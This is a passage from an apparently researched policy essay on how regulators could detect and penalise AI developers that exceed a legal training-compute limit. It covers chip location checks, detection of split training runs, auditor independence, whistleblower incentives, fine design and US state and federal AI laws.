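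Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, who worked with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen to assess ways to check whether an exported chip is still where it should be. They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network structure or signal delay. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met these criteria, and CSET recommends that the Commerce Department let companies choose any method that meets all four.

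In the signal-delay method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear nearer than it is because the reply can't be sped up.

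CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, varying the cost and the number of diverted chips each method would catch. In every scenario, signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

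One weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it to answer location checks from somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its small physical differences instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

Locating chips by signal delay works less well for enforcing a training limit than for export controls. Export officials want to know which country a chip is in, so an error of 100 kilometres seldom matters. But a developer's undeclared chips could be a few streets from its declared ones, and signal delay can't distinguish the two buildings because one extra millisecond in the measured round trip corresponds to about 100 kilometres. Signal delay would be more useful for confirming that registered chips still exist and still respond.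 An inspector could then visit those that have stopped responding.

American law may soon require some of this. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced chips abroad and tell the government if they suspect diversion. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported in early December 2026 that Congress was still considering such measures.

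The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since given Foster's account some support. It now requires certain foreign cloud companies to install its tracking software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a customer that refuses.

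The bill would also let the Commerce Department accept "periodic on-site audits" in place of signal delay. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a company that knows the date can move its chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and whoever enforces a training limit should insist on surprise audits.

Such visits need staff. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026) quotes a member of Congress who said only 11 American officers were checking exported goods overseas. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reports that such inspections have historically covered less than 1 percent of goods.

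Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act would do little to enforce a domestic training limit, because it covers only chips outside the United States and the largest American developers have many of their chips there at home. A regulator would need a separate domestic registry, and would also have to cover chips that developers rent abroad. The UN board warns that renting chips in another country gets around any check based on shipments or location.

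### Runs split across rented chips

A firm can also hide a large run by dividing it into jobs that each stay below the limit. Banks call a similar tactic structuring, in which a customer splits a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid triggering a report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find split runs in cloud companies' records.

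The proposed method starts by sorting jobs. For each job, the cloud company records the total operations, the operations per second and the speed of data exchange between machines, and compares each with a threshold. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. If the legal limit is 10^26 FLOP, the total-operations threshold for a single job would be 10^24 FLOP, so that the pieces of a split run still attract attention.

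The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. An inspector takes a closer look if the total passes the legal limit, or if the combined speed is high enough to finish a forbidden run within three or four years. Seferis and Fist reason that a model that took longer to train would be obsolete before it was ready.

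The paper argues that a customer can't disguise a training job by adding fake activity, because the job still needs its operations, speed and data exchange. Fake activity can raise these measurements but not lower them. The paper acknowledges an exception for training whose parts exchange almost no data, but suggests that current methods can't do this at the scale of the largest models.

Seferis and Fist ran no experiment and report no error rates. They accept false alarms in order to miss little, because they assume that only a few companies can afford the largest runs. That is reasonable for a high limit. The speed threshold has to be about 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of some 1,070 H100s, to keep a run of 10^26 FLOP from finishing in three years. Few customers rent that many. For the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold falls to 11 H100s, and inspectors would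 have to check a very large number of ordinary businesses.

The method also depends on knowing who the customer is. Seferis and Fist assume that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and share the results with one another or with a regulator. A developer that rents through several companies with no visible link to it would appear as unrelated customers. In the largest chip-smuggling case so far, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of chips through such a company.

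Chips that a firm owns produce no cloud records. A regulator could add up the jobs in the firm's own usage log, but the total for a large fleet would exceed every threshold within hours. Adding up jobs is therefore most useful for checking whether a developer has rented extra capacity.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Finding unrecorded computing inside a firm depends heavily on auditors, but in most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, and other companies may hesitate to hire an auditor known for strictness. Even without bribery, this can distort the results if the auditor is slightly lenient on each doubtful point.

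Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured the effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. Those factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports had been accurate.

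Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down whatever number would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

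If every factory the old auditors reported was a real violator, they reported about one violator in eight. At that detection rate, it would take a fine of about 16 billion dollars to deter the hypothetical firm that stands to gain 2 billion. Better auditors can therefore deter violations as effectively as a very large increase in penalties.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements each contributed to the improvement. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the full effect.

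The AI Futures Project wants auditors inside AI companies to have the same access as privileged employees. This arrangement does not remove the auditors' conflict of interest, and sharing an office with the staff may make it worse. Under a system modeled on Gujarat's, the regulator would choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on all developers, and move them between firms. A second team would repeat part of their work without knowing the first team's results.

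Parts of this approach are harder to apply to AI than to smoke. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, while a training limit might apply to only five or ten developers, and an auditor might hope to work for one of them later. Banning auditors from taking such jobs for a few years would help, but fewer people would be willing to audit. Rotation exposes each firm's secrets to more outsiders, some of whom have just audited a competitor. AI audits are also harder to repeat. A chimney usually emits much the same smoke a week later, but a finished training job leaves only what the firm has saved, so the rules must require firms to keep code, data and saved copies of models long enough for a second team to check them.

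Paying auditors for accuracy also requires a way to check their answers. A second measurement of smoke can show whether the first was accurate, but two auditors may disagree about whether a project is safety research with no agreed way to settle it. The Gujarat system would therefore suit a cap on the size of single runs better than a cap on the share of compute used for research.

### Employees who report violations

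Employees may already know about a violation that auditors would find only if they asked for the right records. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 percent of cases, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator (7 percent). Journalists and industry-specific regulators accounted for 13 percent each.

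Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Rewards seem to have made up for some of this harm. In health care, where an American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may also contribute to this gap.

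These percentages describe only frauds that came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors in 2002, and investors, journalists and regulators examined those clients more closely than usual. More frauds came to light at these companies than at similar ones with other auditors. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than the rest, and if the scrutiny exposed every fraud, about one fraud in three comes to light in normal times. Some frauds presumably stayed hidden despite the scrutiny, so the true share may be lower.

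The one-in-three detection rate for fraud is the closest figure to a measured probability of detecting a forbidden training run, but the two offences are different. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It based this on the same fraud figure and a 25 percent rate for tax evasion, so the smuggling estimates aren't separate evidence.

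By a rough check against these numbers, whistleblowers alone fall well short of deterring violations, though the AI Futures Project suggests they might be enough if penalties were harsh. If a third of violations come to light and employees expose 17 percent of those, employees expose about 6 percent of all violations, and deterring the hypothetical firm would take a fine of about 35 billion dollars. If employees instead expose 41 percent, the share from health care, they expose about 14 percent of all violations, and the fine falls to about 15 billion. The firm can pay only 5 billion, so even with forfeiture the chance of detection would have to be about 29 percent.

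The comparison with accounting fraud may be too pessimistic. A few people in a finance department can run an accounting fraud, while a large training run needs engineers, data centre staff and managers. If each person who knows has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent with ten people and 87 percent with a hundred. AI workers may also be more willing than most to report violations. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project proposes that officials interview staff, so that an employee who wanted to protect the firm would have to lie rather than stay silent.

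A firm can respond by telling fewer people and choosing them for loyalty. This is probably getting easier, because AI agents can now do some of the work that once needed engineers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rate the effectiveness of both whistleblowing and interviews as unclear, because whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices and interviews depend on how well they lie. Their working paper concerns treaties between states. The doubts should be smaller for a company, because states can threaten whistleblowers with far worse than dismissal.

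Harsh penalties could also make people less likely to report violations unless the law protects them. An engineer who worked on a forbidden run could go to prison along with her managers, and a fine that ruined the company would make her shares worthless and put her colleagues out of work. The AI Futures Project's claim therefore seems doubtful for small runs, but plausible for large runs that many people know about, provided that the law offers whistleblowers immunity, money and protection from dismissal.

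### Rewards and leniency

The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when a case brings in more than 1 million dollars. Even 10 percent of an 8 billion dollar fine would be 800 million dollars, more than almost any employee's salary and shares. A reward program for reporting violations of a training limit could probably work with a smaller percentage.

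If a whistleblower's reward grows with the fine, and the fine rises with every FLOP above the limit, an employee who learns of a forbidden run in its first week would earn more by waiting until the run has grown. The law could prevent this by basing the reward on the size of the run when the employee first learned of it, or by cutting the reward for each week of delay. It would also need to set up a fund for rewards, since a case may end in forfeiture or prison and bring in no money.

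Leniency can get people who took part in a violation to report it. The best evidence comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began to guarantee immunity to the first member that confessed before an investigation had started, and to its employees who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each member now had to worry that another would confess first, which made the agreement less stable.

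Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, counted the cartels that the department uncovered between 1985 and 2005. Discoveries jumped just after the change and later fell below their earlier level. He reads the jump as better detection and the fall as a sign that fewer cartels were forming, and he uses a model to estimate each effect at roughly 60 percent. Because nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden, the fall may also be partly due to surviving cartels becoming more careful.

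A forbidden run may involve only one company, with no partner that might report it. Leniency would then have to give employees a reason to report one another, or the developer and its suppliers a reason to report each other. The chip dealer, the data centre landlord and the contractor who installed the machines all know something about the run, and immunity for the first to come forward gives each a reason to report quickly. Immunity should exclude whoever ordered the run, because otherwise an executive could start one, profit from it and confess in time to escape punishment. This immunity is separate from the lower fine for a firm that reports its own violation.

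### Combining several weak channels

None of these channels has to be reliable alone. If they are independent, a violation escapes only if every one of them misses it, so the overall chance of detection with three channels is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose inventories have a 20 percent chance of exposing the hypothetical firm's violation, auditors 30 percent and employees 15 percent. These numbers are invented but close to the rates above. The chance that all three miss the violation is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.85, or about 48 percent, so the chance of detection is 52 percent. Without forfeiture, the fine needed is then 3.8 billion dollars, which the firm can pay, rather than the 6.7 billion needed with auditors alone, which is more than it can pay.

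Combining channels adds much less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose that half of all violations are hidden too well for any channel to expose, and that each channel finds twice the share of the other half. Each channel still finds the same share overall, but together they find only 42 percent of all violations. In the worst case, inventories and employees expose only violations that the auditors would have found anyway.

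| How the channels' failures are related | Overall detection probability | Fine needed without forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | $3.8 billion |
| Half of violations escape all three | 42% | $4.8 billion |
| Auditors find everything the others find | 30% | $6.7 billion |

Inventories, auditors and whistleblowers are likely to miss the same sites. An undeclared data centre with a small, loyal staff is missing from the registry, the auditors never visit it, and few people could report it. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence work by governments. That description is fair for chips at known sites, but inspectors can't install taps or sensors at a site they don't know about, and whistleblowing and interviews both depend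 on the same employees being willing to disclose it.

Even these averages are too favourable, because the firm chooses how to hide. Deterrence depends on the probability of detecting the best hiding method the firm knows. If it knows one that escapes every channel, it will use it, and a 52 percent detection probability across all violations won't deter it.

Every channel also produces false leads. If each of the three has a 2 percent chance of producing a false lead against an innocent firm, the firm has a nearly 6 percent chance of facing at least one. A regulator should therefore treat a result from one channel as a reason to investigate with the others. If four in five true leads end in proof, the 52 percent chance of a true lead becomes a 42 percent chance of proof.

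Regulators could learn much about how well these methods work before relying on them. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which friendly experts try to defeat a system. A regulator could pay a team to hide a cluster of chips or plant false log entries without telling the inspectors and auditors, then record which of them detected the deception. After enough trials, it would know how often each method succeeds and how often they all miss the same deception.

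## Penalties for a single violation

A mismatch between a firm's log and a count of its chips gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it rarely proves that the firm exceeded its training limit. Firms file many reports and seldom break the rule, so even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

### From alarm to proof

Suppose twenty developers each file a usage report every two weeks, or 520 reports a year in total, and one of those reports hides a violation. The regulator runs an automatic test that flags 80 percent of reports hiding a violation and 1 percent of honest ones. In an average year, the test produces 0.8 true alarms and, from the 519 honest reports, about 5.2 false ones, so only about 13 percent of alarms are real. If the regulator fined every firm it flagged, each honest developer would have a 23 percent chance of at least one wrongful fine a year. Even with a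 false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about 40 percent of alarms would be false.

A better approach is to use the test as a cheap first stage and investigate the reports it flags. Before the test, the odds that a given report hides a violation are 1 to 519. The test is 80 times as likely to flag such a report as an honest one, so a flag raises the odds to 80 to 519. If investigators confirm 90 percent of the real violations that reach them and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the false alarms, a confirmation multiplies the odds by another 90, to about 14 to 1, or a probability of 93 percent. They would need to examine only about six reports a year.

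Because the investigators miss some real violations, the overall chance of detection falls from 80 to 72 percent. Without forfeiture, the fine needed to deter the hypothetical firm that stands to gain $2 billion rises from $2.5 billion to about $2.8 billion. That increase seems justified because far fewer innocent firms are punished.

The odds multiply like this only if the investigation uses evidence that doesn't share the test's errors. Investigators who only reread the log would probably repeat the mistake that caused the alarm, so they need to interview staff, read code, compare power readings or repeat some of the jobs. They also can't make up for a first test that flags too many honest reports. If the test caught 95 percent of violations but flagged 5 percent of honest reports, they would have 27 reports a year to investigate, and 23 percent of the violations they confirmed would be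 false.

In an American civil case, the government usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The 13 percent probability after a flag alone falls far short of that. The 93 percent probability after an investigation would meet the civil standard but might not satisfy a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Two American proposals from 2026 follow a similar sequence, though neither concerns a training limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have developers file quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research. The government could then order a "for-cause" examination by accredited private verifiers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would make large developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security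 could demand documents and take testimony under oath, but would have to offer a company a hearing before fining it.

### When records are missing

Investigators depend on records, so a guilty firm has a reason to lose them. If investigators can prove 72 percent of violations with complete records but only 20 percent without them, the firm is better off without the records unless it is penalized for losing them.

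The law can remove this advantage by requiring the regulator to treat every missing GPU-hour as forbidden training unless the firm shows otherwise. A fleet of 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed performs 10^25 FLOP in about three days, so a three-day gap in its records would put the firm over a limit of 10^25 FLOP. American rules for power plants similarly fill gaps in emissions data with high estimates.

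The firm must be able to rebut the presumption, because honest firms lose records too. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a seven-hour gap would be enough to convict the owner of the same fleet, and an ordinary software failure can last that long. An honest firm can usually point to other evidence, such as low power use, which suggests its chips were idle, or customers' own records of what they bought. The presumption also shouldn't apply if the regulator's own device caused the gap.

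The law must also say what firms have to keep. California requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published safety documents, but that duty doesn't cover chip records. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve its model's weights and operating data after an emergency order. For a training limit, the duty to keep records should begin when a training job starts, because a firm may delete the evidence before an order arrives.

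### Grades of violation

A late log is usually the least serious violation, so a small daily fine and a chance to correct the mistake should be enough. The Kill Switch Act would excuse minor violations and technical defects if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. Thirty days is generous for a usage log, since 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The grace period should therefore cover only gaps too small to hide a forbidden run, and the presumption should apply to larger ones.

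A careless overshoot is more serious because the firm ends up with a stronger model than the law allows, whatever it intended. An engineer might misjudge how many operations a job needs or forget to count a restarted run. The regulator could order the firm to return to the last copy of the model it saved below the limit. That would take away most of what the firm gained without destroying months of lawful work. A moderate fine would give firms a reason to leave a safety margin.

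A deliberate overshoot calls for the full penalty. Intent is hard to prove, but large runs require planning. A firm has to reserve chips and approve a budget, which leaves documents. If firms also had to file the planned size of each large run, the regulator could compare the plan with the result. A firm that used 102 percent of its allowance after planning to use 95 percent probably made a mistake, but a mistake would almost certainly not explain a firm using three times the limit after planning to use half.

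Falsified records should carry the heaviest penalty. Once a firm has exceeded the limit, it has to decide whether to record the run truthfully. Let F be the fine for the overshoot, a the chance that the regulator proves it from a truthful log, and b the chance that it proves it despite a false one. If X is the additional fine for falsifying the log, lying doesn't pay when

b(F + X) ≥ aF, or X ≥ F(a − b)/b

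If a false log cuts the chance of proof from 80 to 25 percent, the fine for falsification (X) must be at least 2.2 times the fine for the overshoot (F). For the hypothetical firm, F is $2.5 billion, so X must be at least $5.5 billion. If both fines were $2.5 billion, the firm would save money by lying, because a 25 percent chance of paying both, or $5 billion, costs less on average than an 80 percent chance of paying $2.5 billion. In general, X must exceed F whenever a false log cuts the chance of proof by more than half.

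If a false log entry is a separate offence, the case is also easier to prove, because a prosecutor can show that the entry is false without calculating the size of the whole run or deciding which experiments count toward it.

The state laws on frontier AI do not grade violations this way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same maximum fine for a late document and a materially false statement. A developer with something embarrassing to report therefore risks no larger fine by lying than by filing nothing, and the regulator is more likely to notice a missing document than a lie. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A law on training limits would need a similar exemption, because some compute figures are estimates.

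### Four ways to set the sum

A law can set a fixed fine for each violation, or a fine that rises with the number of days, the FLOP above the limit, or the cost of the computing. The table below compares these methods for a training run that exceeds the limit by 10^26 FLOP. In the base case, the firm uses 100,000 H100s at half their peak speed for about 23 days, at a cost of roughly $110 million. Each method starts with the $8 billion fine needed to deter the hypothetical firm if the chance of detection is 25 percent.

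| Basis of the fine | Base case | Five times as many chips | Chip time at half the price | Same gain from a tenth of the compute | Twice the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| About $340 million a day | $8 billion | $1.6 billion | $8 billion | $0.8 billion | $16 billion |
| $80 million per 10^24 FLOP over the limit | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $0.8 billion | $16 billion |
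| About 70 times the compute cost | $8 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion | $0.8 billion | $16 billion |

In the three middle columns, the firm gains as much as in the base case, so the fine should still be $8 billion. The fixed fine meets that requirement, but it gives the firm no reason to stop once it has crossed the limit. People could also dispute how many violations occurred, since one long run could count as a single violation or as one for every false report about it.

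The daily fine favours large developers because they can finish a run faster. It makes more sense for violations where the harm comes from the delay, such as refusing to file a log or to stop a run after the regulator orders it.

A fine based on computing costs falls as chips get cheaper, even if the model is worth just as much. Its advantage is that courts are used to working with costs. The regulator should use market prices, because a firm with its own data centres has a lot of freedom in calculating what a run cost. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, based some of its fines on compute costs. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz welcomed an amendment that replaced the developer's own figure with average prices at the time of training.

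A fine per FLOP is probably the best of the four options for penalizing the overshoot itself. It is based on the quantity that the law limits, and it doesn't depend on how many chips the firm used or what it paid for them. Its main weakness is that it shrinks as algorithms improve. If a firm can train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the fine also falls by nine-tenths, so the regulator would have to raise the rate from time to time.

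The rate must also be high enough to deter small overshoots. Suppose each doubling of compute beyond the limit is worth $2 billion to the firm. At 25 percent detection, deterring a full doubling requires a fine of $8 billion. The first 10 percent above the limit is worth about $275 million, so deterring it requires a fine of $1.1 billion, but under a constant rate based on the full doubling the firm would owe only $0.8 billion. Deterring even the smallest overshoot would require a rate about 44 percent higher. At that rate, a firm just 1 percent over the limit would owe about $115 million, so careless overshoots would need a discount.

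### What American laws and bills would charge

None of the American laws and bills examined here penalises a firm simply for exceeding a training cap, but their penalties for other violations show how much legislatures have been willing to fine AI developers.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI act, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The fines apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers can be fined for failing to publish a required document or report a serious incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking their own safety frameworks.

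That last ground may be the closest current law comes to a training limit. If a developer promised in its framework not to train above a certain size, exceeding that size would seem to violate the act. But the firm could legally change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for much the same conduct as California's act covers. It also forbids large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without filing a statement identifying themselves and their owners. A missing or false statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

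Illinois has the same maximum fines and daily charge. It also penalizes developers that fail to get an annual independent audit, which it requires from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The Illinois act bars financial ties between auditor and developer, and bars pay that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, as factories did under the system that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

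The Kill Switch Act has larger penalties. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) names Ted Lieu, a Democrat, as its sponsor and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, as co-sponsor. A company would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a shutdown capability and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The government could issue such an order only after certain incidents, such as a loss of control over an AI system. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

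The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Before 2027, the act would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the maximum fine would have been 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. The fines would have applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm or significant property damage, according to the National Law Review.

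The next table shows what each text's largest penalties would cost the hypothetical firm if they applied to a forbidden run from which the firm expects to gain $2 billion.

| Text | What it actually punishes | Largest fine | Expected penalty at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | $1 million | $0.25 million |
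| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million | $0.25 million, then $0.75 million |
| Illinois act | The same, and missing audits | $1 million, then $3 million | $0.25 million, then $0.75 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation lasting 30 days | Lacking a shutdown capability or failing to report incidents | $60 million | $15 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, order disobeyed for 30 days | Disobeying an emergency order | $600 million | $150 million |
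| SB 1047, for a run costing $110 million | Violations causing serious harm | $11 million, then $33 million | $2.8 million, then $8.3 million |

Counting violations separately would help very little. If the firm hid its run in 26 fortnightly reports and a court treated each report as a separate violation, the fines in New York or Illinois could reach $76 million. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $19 million, about 1 percent of the gain.

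The comparison is somewhat unfair to the state laws, which are meant to get firms to disclose information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging around requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. A large developer saves little by not publishing a document, so a $1 million fine and bad publicity may be enough to make it comply. The same fine would be far too small to enforce a rule that costs billions to obey.

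The trend has also been toward smaller fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. A California Legislature analysis records a cut from $10 million to $1 million in SB 53. A legislature that adopted a training cap would have to make fines much larger.

A U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal evaluation programme. A minimum instead of a maximum would allow fines to grow with the gain from a violation, but would make it harder for a developer to predict what a mistake would cost.

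Under the Kill Switch Act, the chance of detecting a company that disobeyed a shutdown order would be close to 100 percent, because the government would have to check that the company had complied. The bill's fine of $20 million a day would therefore deter any company that gained less than that by disobeying. But a company earning $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day and might prefer to pay the fine. The bill also lets the government go to court, where a judge could order the shutdown and punish continued defiance as contempt.

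### Deleting the model

The United States has a precedent for making a firm forfeit a model. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. In a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children.

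These cases show that a regulator can demand the deletion of a model as well as the data behind it. But both companies agreed to the orders, and neither depended on its models as heavily as a frontier developer does. The FTC acted because the companies had allegedly collected or used data unlawfully. A developer that exceeded a training limit may have used only lawful data, so regulators would need a separate power to order deletion for exceeding the limit.

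Deletion is hard to enforce mainly because a model is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector can watch a firm delete every copy on a list but can't confirm that the list is complete. A hash of the weights would let the regulator find exact copies in the firm's storage, but not altered ones. The firm may also have used the model to generate training data for another model.

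A copy of a deleted model is little use to a firm without chips to run it. Usage logs that record which model handled each request would make the deleted model hard to sell or to use widely inside the company. The deletion order should also cover models trained on the forbidden model's output, which auditors could trace through the logged datasets. A small team using the model on undeclared chips might still escape notice.

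Deleting the model immediately would destroy evidence that the firm or the regulator might need on appeal. The regulator should first have the firm stop using the model and place one copy in sealed storage outside the firm's control. After a final judgment, the court could order that copy deleted or keep it sealed until the law allowed models of that size. Keeping it sealed would take away the firm's lead without wasting the computing used to train the model.

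If customers already rely on the model, a sudden shutdown could harm people who broke no rule. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to an earlier version. Orders against a forbidden model could give customers a short period to switch, but the firm should forfeit its income from that period.

Letting only a judge take a model away would suit a training limit, because it protects companies against arbitrary decisions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which only a judge could halt a model, at the request of the Department of Commerce. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That test would not suit a training limit, because a cap on compute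 exists so that regulators can act without first proving that a particular model is dangerous.

### Executives and engineers

The hypothetical firm can't pay the $8 billion in fines for overshooting and falsifying records, or even the smaller fine that would be enough if combined with forfeiture. Penalties for the people who made the decision could help make up the shortfall. The million-dollar fines in the three state laws apply only to companies.

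The mildest measure is a signed certification, in which an executive would state with each report that the log is complete and that no run exceeded the limit. The United States already requires this kind of certification for company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can face up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill on AI developers, would have expanded the crime of perjury. Illinois also requires a signature, but from the lead auditor rather than an executive.

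Executives who must sign for the figures have a reason to ask how their staff produced them, and will find it harder to claim later that nobody told them. But they may just collect signatures from their subordinates and learn no more than before, or the firm might have a junior compliance officer sign instead. The law should therefore require the chief executive and whoever controls the allocation of chips to sign, and to describe how they checked the log.

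Personal fines take back some of what an executive gained from the violation, but they are limited by the executive's wealth. For the fines to work, the law would have to ban companies from paying them or buying insurance against them. The law could also make executives hold their shares for several years and forfeit them if a violation comes to light. This would take away the main source of their gain, even if they had left the firm.

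A ban from the industry works even against people with few assets. British financial regulators can already bar senior managers from working in finance. Suppose an AI engineer earns $2 million a year and could earn $300,000 elsewhere. A ten-year ban would cost her $17 million before discounting. With a 25 percent chance of detection, that would deter her from helping with a violation for a bonus of up to about $4 million. It would do less to deter a founder who is already rich and could still influence the company as a shareholder. Bans also remove expertise from a field with few specialists, and a banned engineer might move to a country that doesn't enforce the ban.

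Prison is the strongest threat, but prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and usually show what the defendant knew. In a large company, one person may set the goal, another reserve the chips and a third write the log, so nobody has clearly committed the whole offence. If the definition of a training run is disputed, executives could face prison for interpreting it in a way that a court later rejects. Fear of that could make careful people avoid lawful work near the limit.

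These objections are weaker for falsified records. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstruction for hiding a data breach from the FTC during an investigation, and he later received probation. The prosecutors didn't have to show that he had caused the breach. Prison for lying to the regulator or tampering with a recording device would similarly punish conduct that people can recognise as wrong, whatever they think of the compute limit. Prison would be excessive for carelessly exceeding the limit.

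The threat of prison could discourage engineers from reporting a forbidden run, so criminal liability should apply only to people who knowingly falsify records or disable monitoring, and those who report the run early should receive immunity. An executive usually needs help to falsify a log, and personal liability gives an engineer a strong reason to refuse.

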